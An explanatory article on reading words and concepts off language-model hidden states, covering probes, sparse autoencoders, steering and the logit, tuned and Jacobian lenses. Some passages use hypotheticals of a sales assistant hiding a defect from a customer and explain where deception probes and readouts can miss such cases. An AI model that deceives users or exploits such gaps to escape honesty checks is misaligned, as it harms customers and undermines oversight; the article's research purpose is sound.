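# Reading words and labels off the hidden states of language models

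## Hidden states, directions and the vocabulary

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't understand just by looking at them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what these vectors represent, and they turn them into words in two main ways. They can multiply a vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, and read off the words that score highest. Or they can look for a direction in the space of vectors that seems to correspond to a concept, and give that direction a name, such as "French" or "deception".

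"Deception" is the most important label to get right. A developer who could read it reliably off a model's internal vectors could check the model's honesty without relying on anything the model writes. But labeling a vector with a word makes a claim about that vector, and the claim can be wrong in several ways. Telling these apart requires knowing roughly where the vectors come from.

### From a token to a prediction

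Nearly all current language models are transformers and share one basic design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step. The model splits a text such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The explanation below follows the last token, "is".

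The model looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and takes out a vector of $d$ numbers. In small models $d$ may be in the hundreds, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions (this is how something about "France" reaches the position of "is"), and a feed-forward block, which works on one position alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes another vector of the same length and adds it on:

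$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. A hidden state, or activation, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

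After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to keep its size within bounds. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common simplification, skips the subtraction. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit.

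Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits 3, 1 and 0, the powers would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

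The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, scores which tokens are likely to come next. Despite its name, it does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and then immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is predict common successors, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The scores therefore need not reflect what the text is about, which matters for the first way of reading vectors. A hidden state from the middle of the model has the same length as the final one, so a researcher can multiply it by $W_U$ too, which is the idea behind a tool known as the logit lens.

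### Scores along a direction

Multiplying by $W_U$ means computing many dot products, each of which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For example, if a hidden state is (3, 1) and a direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This score measures how far the state reaches along the direction. The state (4, −3) is longer, but its score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because it lies at a right angle to the direction.

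A logit is the dot product of the final vector with one token's column of $W_U$. A "deception score" is also a dot product, of a hidden state with a vector that a researcher has named "deception". Training fixed the columns of $W_U$ and tied each to a token, but a researcher has to find the "deception" vector and argue that the name fits.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and a model's hidden state is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its current form. An older observation about word vectors had already suggested this kind of structure. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

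The hypothesis holds for many concepts and fails for some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The survey also describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that told black stones from white ones, but accuracy was only 62% to 75%. When they looked for directions that told "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did keep track of the board, but by whose stones they were rather than by color, the distinction a person would have named first.

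### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model that writes about many subjects presumably needs to represent far more than $d$ concepts. It can do this if the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because any given passage involves only a few concepts.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only one concept is present, with strength 1, the three scores are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative scores to zero gives exactly the right answer. If all three are equally present, their directions cancel and the hidden state is zero, just as it is when no concepts are present. How often concepts occur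 together also mattered in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Given five concepts and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important when the concepts were often present together. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose at most $k$ concepts are present at once and every score must be right to within $\epsilon$. It is enough to choose directions whose overlaps all stay below $\epsilon/k$, since $k$ disturbances below that size add up to less than $\epsilon$. The number of dimensions needed for $m$ concepts then grows only like $k^2 \log m$. The paper also proves that one cannot do much better with dot products.

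Superposition causes cross-talk between labels. A score along the "deception" direction includes a small contribution from every other concept whose direction overlaps with it, so a high score may come from several of those concepts at once.

Garg and colleagues point out that the best vector for detecting a concept may not be the vector that the concept adds. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). If we score texts for "cat" along (1, 0), "happy" adds 0.6 to the score. If we score along (1, −0.75) instead, "cat" still adds 1 but "happy" adds 0. A concept may therefore have no single vector that can be called its direction.

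### The tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's hidden states in order to undo superposition. It rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary, each with an activation strength $f_i$ of zero or more, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training penalises both the error of this sum and the total strength of the activations. The second penalty pushes nearly all the $f_i$ to zero. A feature is one dictionary direction together with its activation strength (many papers also use the word for any concept that a model represents). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded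 to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. "Golden Gate Bridge" is that feature's label, a short name that somebody adds afterwards because training produces only numbers. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the hidden states, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

A linear probe starts from a concept instead. Researchers collect hidden states from two sets of labelled examples, say positive and negative words, and fit the direction that best separates them. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used this method with a few dozen adjectives in the small model GPT-2. They also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average hidden state of the negative words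 from that of the positive ones, and got almost the same direction.

A probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. A strongly active feature doesn't prove that the model uses the information either, because a later layer may cancel it, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the model while it runs.

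Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a glowing film review while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction, and the continuations became steadily more hostile to the film. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding a "blissful" direction at the words describing an activity made the model choose that activity more often, and adding a "hostile" direction there made the model choose it less often.

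Ablation removes a direction from a hidden state by computing the state's score along the direction and subtracting that multiple of the direction. The state (3, 1) scores 2.6 along (0.6, 0.8), so ablation leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose score is zero. The resulting drop in a model's performance indicates how much the model depended on the direction, provided that ablating an arbitrary direction would not have caused a similar drop. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), ablating a sentiment direction in the model Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy at judging sentiment by 37.2 percentage points, while ablating random directions of equal size lowered it by at most 0.88 points.

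Detectors are usually graded by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if three lies score 5, 3 and 1 and two honest answers score 2 and 0, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

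### Three different claims

A researcher can use these tools to make three similar-sounding claims: that a hidden state scores high on a word, that a direction represents a concept, and that a label is reliable in a new setting. Each claim can be true while the next is false, as the word "lie" shows.

The column of $W_U$ for "lie" picks out places where that word is about to appear, whether in a proverb, a sentence about books on a table or an accusation, so it is not a direction that stands for deception. For example, after the text "Let sleeping dogs", a model's final hidden state will score very high on "lie" because "lie" is the next word, even though the proverb does not involve deception.

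Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer half of a set of geography questions truthfully and half falsely, then fits a probe to the hidden states. On new geography questions, the probe separates false answers from true ones, and steering along its direction turns true answers into false ones. "Lying" is a fair name for the direction in that setting. A company then uses the probe to monitor a sales assistant, which hides a defect from a customer using only true statements. The probe's score may well not change, because nothing in the geography questions resembled this kind of deception.

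Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about what a direction represents is well defined only for a particular model, layer, concept and set of data, so a claim about different data is a new one and needs its own evidence. This is a good reply to the objection that such a direction never represented lying, only false answers about geography. Shi and colleagues divide the evidence more finely, into six levels. The lowest shows only that a hidden state carries some trace of a concept, and the highest requires an account of the model's workings that predicts behaviour not used in fitting it.

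A direction found in one setting can have a much weaker effect in another, even for something as simple as sentiment. Tigges and colleagues fitted a probe to short film reviews made from a template. They then replaced the part of the hidden state that lay along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from a review of the opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's sentiment classification 86.4% of the time in new reviews from the same template, but only 16.8% of the time in real one-sentence reviews. For a direction optimised to produce this reversal, the rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. Random directions had a rate below 1% on both kinds of review, so the sentiment directions still had some effect on the real reviews, though far less than on the template ones.

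A label can also be right about the concept but leave open whom it applies to. Sofroniew and colleagues built a direction for "desperate" from stories about desperate characters. Multiplying it by $W_U$ gives top tokens such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and its score rises when a user writes about an eviction notice after eighteen months without work. But they found that their emotion directions do not, by themselves, persistently track the feelings of any one person or character in a conversation, so a high "desperate" score alone does not establish whether the desperation is the user's or the assistant's.

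## Three ways to project a hidden state onto the vocabulary

The quickest way to turn a hidden state into words is to treat it as if it were the final one: normalise it, multiply it by $W_U$ and see which tokens score highest. Interpretability researchers call any method of this kind a lens, and they call the ranked list of tokens it returns a readout. The three best-known lenses all fit one formula. For a hidden state $h$ at layer $\ell$,

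$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h + c_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's own final normalisation. The matrix $M_\ell$ and the vector $c_\ell$ translate the state into the form that the final layer uses. The logit lens does no translating, so $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $c_\ell$ is zero. The tuned lens learns both by training. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, computes $M_\ell$ from the model's derivatives and has no $c_\ell$. (Because $W_U$ stands on the left in this formula, it has one row per token instead of one column, but the token vectors are the same.)

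### A toy model with three words

The choice of $M_\ell$ can completely change the decoded word. For example, a model might have two-dimensional hidden states and a three-token vocabulary with the rows "lie" = (1, 0), "truth" = (0, 1) and "cat" = (−1, 0). Suppose a middle layer holds the state $h$ = (0, 2). We leave out RMSNorm because it would only rescale the vectors.

The logit lens takes the dot product of $h$ with each row. "Lie" scores 0, "truth" scores 2 and "cat" scores 0, so the readout is "truth". But suppose the remaining layers, on average, turn every vector clockwise by a quarter-turn:

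$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now "lie" scores 2, "truth" scores 0 and "cat" scores −2, so the Jacobian lens returns "lie".

We can also multiply $W_U$ by $J$ first, which gives each token a direction at the middle layer. "Lie" gets (0, 1), "truth" gets (−1, 0) and "cat" gets (0, −1). The middle-layer direction for "lie" is the same as the final-layer direction for "truth", so someone looking for signs of deception in the state (0, 2) would get opposite answers from the two lenses. The state alone doesn't settle which answer is right, because that depends on what the later layers do with it.

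### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. On GPT-2, its readouts moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from one layer to the next. The method became popular because it needs no fitting and takes almost no compute.

The final hidden state equals $h$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It therefore shows what the model would predict next if the remaining layers did nothing.

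*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens returns possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The lens did much worse on other models. It failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family, and Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and OPT. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token at that position.

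They also measured a bias. They averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over many texts and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which roughly means that the lens gave the tokens the model actually uses probabilities 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

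Why does the lens fail, and why mostly in early layers? Belrose and colleagues give three reasons:

- The later layers do not add zero on average. The model may rely on them to supply a constant push, and a lens that leaves it out feeds $W_U$ a kind of vector it never normally receives.
- A few dimensions of the hidden state vary enormously, and they differ from layer to layer. They can swamp the scores.
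- The pattern in which dimensions vary together drifts as more layers separate two states, and it often changes sharply at the last layer.

The third reason, which the toy model illustrates, is that only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$ (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). Any earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. States from earlier layers therefore go through more rotation and mixing before they are mapped to the vocabulary.

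### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair these faults. It gives each layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ accounts for the average change the later layers make to the hidden state, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for changes in how the hidden state encodes information. Both initially leave the hidden state unchanged. Training then adjusts them to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. This requires no labeled examples because the model's output is the target. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

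The tuned lens estimates a model's final output from a given hidden state. It was clearly better at this than the logit lens, with much less bias, and it worked on models where the logit lens had returned nonsense.

That question is a poor way to find out what a model is working on. Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The model has to identify the planet as Mars and then produce its colour, red, but it never writes "Mars". An analyst would want to see "Mars" in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, reports that the tuned lens returns "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appears in some layers, but further down the list.

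This happens because the lens is trained to predict the model's output. Any clue in the hidden state that helps with that prediction lowers the error, whether or not the model has already computed the answer. If an early state shows that the answer will be a colour, the lens does best by ranking likely colours highest at that layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the earliest layers, the tuned lens's $A_\ell$ is close to the identity. When they removed $b_\ell$, its readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in those layers therefore comes from $b_\ell$, a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

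### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, is based on how a small nudge to a hidden state at any position changes the model's final hidden states at that position and every later one. For a small enough nudge, the change is linear, so it can be described by a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the final state changes as number $j$ of the nudged state changes.

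A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things: what a direction generally makes the model say, and what it happens to do in that text. Gurnee and colleagues average to keep the first:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; s,\; u \ge s}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(u)}{\partial h_\ell(s)}$$

The average runs over starting positions $s$, over the same and later positions $u$, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text like the model's training data. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

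$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

It answers the question: which words does a state like this tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts?

A lens that includes effects on later positions can rank a word highly even when that word is unlikely to come next. In the sentence "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model can already look up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens aimed only at the next token would probably not rank it highly.

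A few details of the fitting affect the result. For their main lens, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the released code skips the first 16 positions of each passage, which have unusual statistics because other positions attend to them so heavily. They also note that the code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. Summing gives every pair of positions equal weight, and the normalisation removes the difference in overall size.

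On the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, "Spiders" appears in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24, well before it appears in the logit lens. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model writes about "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere" while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gives the name of the unmentioned sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens, applied to the same hidden state, returns punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001.

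### Why a derivative differs from a regression

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace many layers with one matrix, but they return very different words. The tuned lens uses a regression and the Jacobian lens uses a derivative, and these treat the model's later conclusions differently.

Suppose a middle layer stores a single number $m$, the strength of "Mars", which is 4 in texts that involve Mars and 0 in all others. The later layers pass $m$ on unchanged to the final score for "Mars". They also look up the planet's colour by adding 10 to the final score for "red" whenever $m$ is above 2.

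A regression fits a line to its training cases. The score for "red" rises from 0 to 10 as $m$ goes from 0 to 4, so the slope is 2.5. For "Mars" the slope is 1. For a state with $m$ = 4, the regression predicts 10 for "red" and 4 for "Mars", so its top word is "red".

Raising $m$ from 4 to 4.01 raises the score for "Mars" by 0.01 but leaves the score for "red" at 10, because $m$ had already passed the threshold. Raising $m$ from 0 to 0.01 leaves "red" at 0. The derivative with respect to $m$ is 1 for "Mars" and 0 for "red" in every case, so the averages are also 1 and 0. Given $m$ = 4, a lens built from these derivatives returns 4 for "Mars" and 0 for "red", so its top word is "Mars".

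The regression includes whatever the model will later compute from Mars. The nudge is too small to trigger the lookup, so the derivative mostly leaves out those later results and shows what the state holds now. Real layers have smoother thresholds than this, so the Jacobian will include some of the later computation.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove when the difference vanishes. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian of a function $f$, written $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$, equals the slope of the best-fitting regression exactly:

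$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The Mars example shows why. If $m$ followed a bell curve, it would sometimes fall right at the threshold, where a tiny change switches "red" on and the slope is very large. These rare cases would raise the average slope to the regression's slope. They never occur in the example because $m$ is always 0 or 4.

Yan and colleagues therefore describe the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear readout of the model's future states, with an error that grows towards the early layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument because real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The two lenses produce different readouts, which is consistent with that objection but can't prove it, because the tuned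 lens also differs in targeting only the next token, not later ones.

Ostrow and colleagues give another account of which directions the averaging preserves. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the length of $J_\ell v$ is the product of three factors: how strongly a nudge along $v$ affects the final states, how steady the effect is across later positions, and how similar it is across contexts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. A direction that pushes the model towards "yes" in half of all contexts and towards "no" in the other half has a large effect each time, but the effects cancel in the average. A concept whose effect varies between contexts may therefore be faint in this lens even where the effect is large. On four open models, the directions that the Jacobian lens favours scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

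### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to compute a known word that is neither in the prompt nor in the answer:

- questions with an intermediate step, such as the one about Mars
- prompts in languages other than English
- arithmetic with several operations
- rhyming couplets, where the model plans the rhyme
- misspelled words
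- passages that suggest a concept without naming it

A word counted as found if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and a single score combined the results for many values of $k$. A lens that always ranked the right word first would score 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six tests. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on the intermediate-step questions and the suggestive passages, and by a large margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the couplets and the suggestive passages, where the next token is a line break or a full stop and reveals nothing about the answer.

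The differences depend heavily on depth:

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | No meaningful readout | Mostly noise |
| About 38–58 | Misses most intermediate words | Eventual output | Begins to find intermediate words |
| About 62–92 | Begins to find intermediate words | Eventual output | Finds intermediate words |
| Last few | Next token | Next token | Next token |

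Since a hit at any layer counts, a lens that finds "Mars" only at layer 62 scores the same as one that finds it at layer 40. The scores therefore understate the Jacobian lens's advantage in the middle layers. They also count only hits, so a lens could do well on this test even if its readouts were full of words unrelated to the model's computation.

A second experiment tested whether the model uses the directions each lens assigns to the intermediate words. On the questions with an intermediate step, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one intermediate word for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those of the other lenses, in models of three sizes.

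The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the next token. The tuned lens is the most accurate at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is less accurate than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this inaccuracy as a strength, because they did not build the Jacobian lens to anticipate the output.

This matters for the one prominent failure to reproduce their results. *J-Lens*, by a self-described beginner, compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on two small versions of GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. But the test measured how well each lens found the model's own next token, where Gurnee and colleagues had found the same weakness. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its construction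 includes effects on later positions. The experiment did not look for intermediate words, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It remains open whether the Jacobian lens is of any use on models this small.

### Cost and replication

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per passage, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. If $d$ is 4,096, then 1,000 passages need about 4.1 million backward passes, which the software runs in batches. Each model needs only one fitting, and reading a hidden state afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication.

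The Jacobian lens can work with far fewer passages. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and found that it beat both older lenses with as few as 10. Using more brought only modest gains.

Outside researchers with an advance draft of the paper fitted a lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages of 128 tokens, and reproduced several of the paper's experiments. At $d$ = 4,096, fitting on 25 passages would take about 102,000 backward passes, a fortieth of the full number. They also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using four passages, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. This second lens seemed to perform reasonably, though they checked it less carefully.

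A few passages may be enough to build the lens because most of the data in the average adds little. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of these pairs of positions accounted for most of the total effect. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, their score for intermediate words, which counts the layers and positions where such a word reaches the top ten, rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1%, the score fell to 16.5, so some of the weaker pairs are useful too.

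### What has replaced the older lenses

The Jacobian lens and its variants have replaced the tuned lens for finding words that a model is working with but has not written. Gurnee and colleagues write that, in their experience, the tuned lens added nothing useful to the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. They still call the logit lens "a very useful tool" because it needs no setup and finds much of the same content in later layers.

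Trained lenses remain the better choice for following how a prediction develops, and the obstacle there has been size. A full matrix and vector for one lens have $d^2 + d$ adjustable numbers, or about 16.8 million when $d$ is 4,096. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, present OmniLens, which learns a much smaller correction to the identity matrix:

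$$M_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_\ell A_\ell$$

Here $A_\ell$ has only $r$ rows and $B_\ell$ only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $r$ = 64, a lens needs about 0.53 million parameters instead of 16.8 million. OmniLens can also save memory in training by comparing probabilities for only part of the vocabulary.

With these savings, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks as well as the residual stream. Most earlier trained lenses were for models of at most 20 billion parameters, although the paper cites concurrent work on models of up to 32 billion. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, enough to show that training at that size is possible but not to produce a finished lens. The smaller correction reduces accuracy somewhat, mainly in early layers. On GPT-2 Small,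 the $r$ = 64 lens agreed with a full tuned lens on the top token 88.8% of the time at the final layer and 56.7% at the first.

OmniLens still targets the model's final output, so, like the tuned lens, it tends to skip ahead to that output. Work on the Jacobian lens has focused instead on the early layers, where its readings are noisy. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the lens fails to read.

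*R-lens* provides evidence for the second explanation. It fits the lens in the same way but changes how the backward pass handles some of the nonlinear steps, for example by treating the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens reads out "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. At the word "Jordan", the R-lens reads out "basketball" at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens at layer 20. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so others can check the comparison.

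Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, which they credit to Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights. The weights are chosen so that, on tasks with a known intermediate word, the lens returns that word. This gives up part of the Jacobian lens's appeal, which was that it didn't have to be fitted to known answers.

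Many users avoid the early layers. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to study uncertainty, fixes the layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth, for example layer 42 of 64. Fixing it in advance also keeps researchers from trying every layer and reporting the one with the most interesting words.

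## What a high-ranked token or a word-list score shows

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so some word comes top whatever the hidden state contains. Suppose an auditor reads a hidden state partway through a model's reply to a customer and finds "deceive" at the top. The model may be working out how to deceive the customer, or it may be about to write "we would never deceive you". The customer may have used the word, or the lens may return "deceive" for many unrelated states. The auditor can't tell from the readout alone which of these explains the result.

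### Four readings of a top token

A high-ranked token has four main readings, and each needs a different test:

- The model is about to write the word. The test is to compare the readout with the next few tokens of the output.
- The model could write the word if asked, but otherwise won't. The test is to ask, and then to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes with it.
- The model is using the concept to work something out. The test is to replace the concept with another one inside the model and see whether the conclusion changes to match.
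- The word comes from the lens. The test is to keep the hidden state the same and change the lens, for instance by fitting it on different text.

Several of these can be true of the same token, but evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

### Words the model writes or could write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the Jacobian lens returned "Soccer", and the model then answered "Soccer". To check that the answer depended on what the lens had read, they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the model, and it answered "Rugby".

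A swap uses the directions that the lens assigns to two words. It measures how much of each direction the hidden state contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone. If the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 7) would become (0.5, 3, 7). Real lens directions are not at right angles, so the two amounts $c$ come from a least-squares fit:

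$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V$ has the two directions as its columns, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with fourteen categories, such as animals and countries. Each time, they swapped in an item that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers, and it reached the top five in 88% of trials.

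That figure is less surprising than it looks, because the Jacobian lens builds each direction from its average effect on the output, so adding the "Rugby" direction should make the model write "Rugby". A harder test starts from a vector found without the lens. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They split this vector into two parts. The first was the closest match that 16 lens directions could make with non-negative weights, and the second was the remainder.

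The lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5% of trials, and on none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers.

The design favored the lens part because the researchers scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. A part with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling made it nearly four times larger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The result is good evidence that lens directions affect the model's answer far more than other directions of equal length, but weaker evidence about how the two parts compare at their natural sizes.

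A word can also rank highly when the model isn't about to write it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the readout across a range of layers, and the model still copied the sentence. In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and added the "lightning" direction to its hidden states while it read the user's message. The model did not mention lightning until it named the planted thought in its reply. It named the right concept in most trials.

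In these experiments, telling the model to ignore a concept made that concept appear in the readout more often than saying nothing about it, and simply mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. This is a problem for auditors, since "deceive" might rank highly only because a company's instructions include "never deceive the customer".

### Whether the model uses the concept

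Gurnee and colleagues also used swaps to test whether the model relies on the intermediate words that the lens finds. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the answer that fits the new word the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

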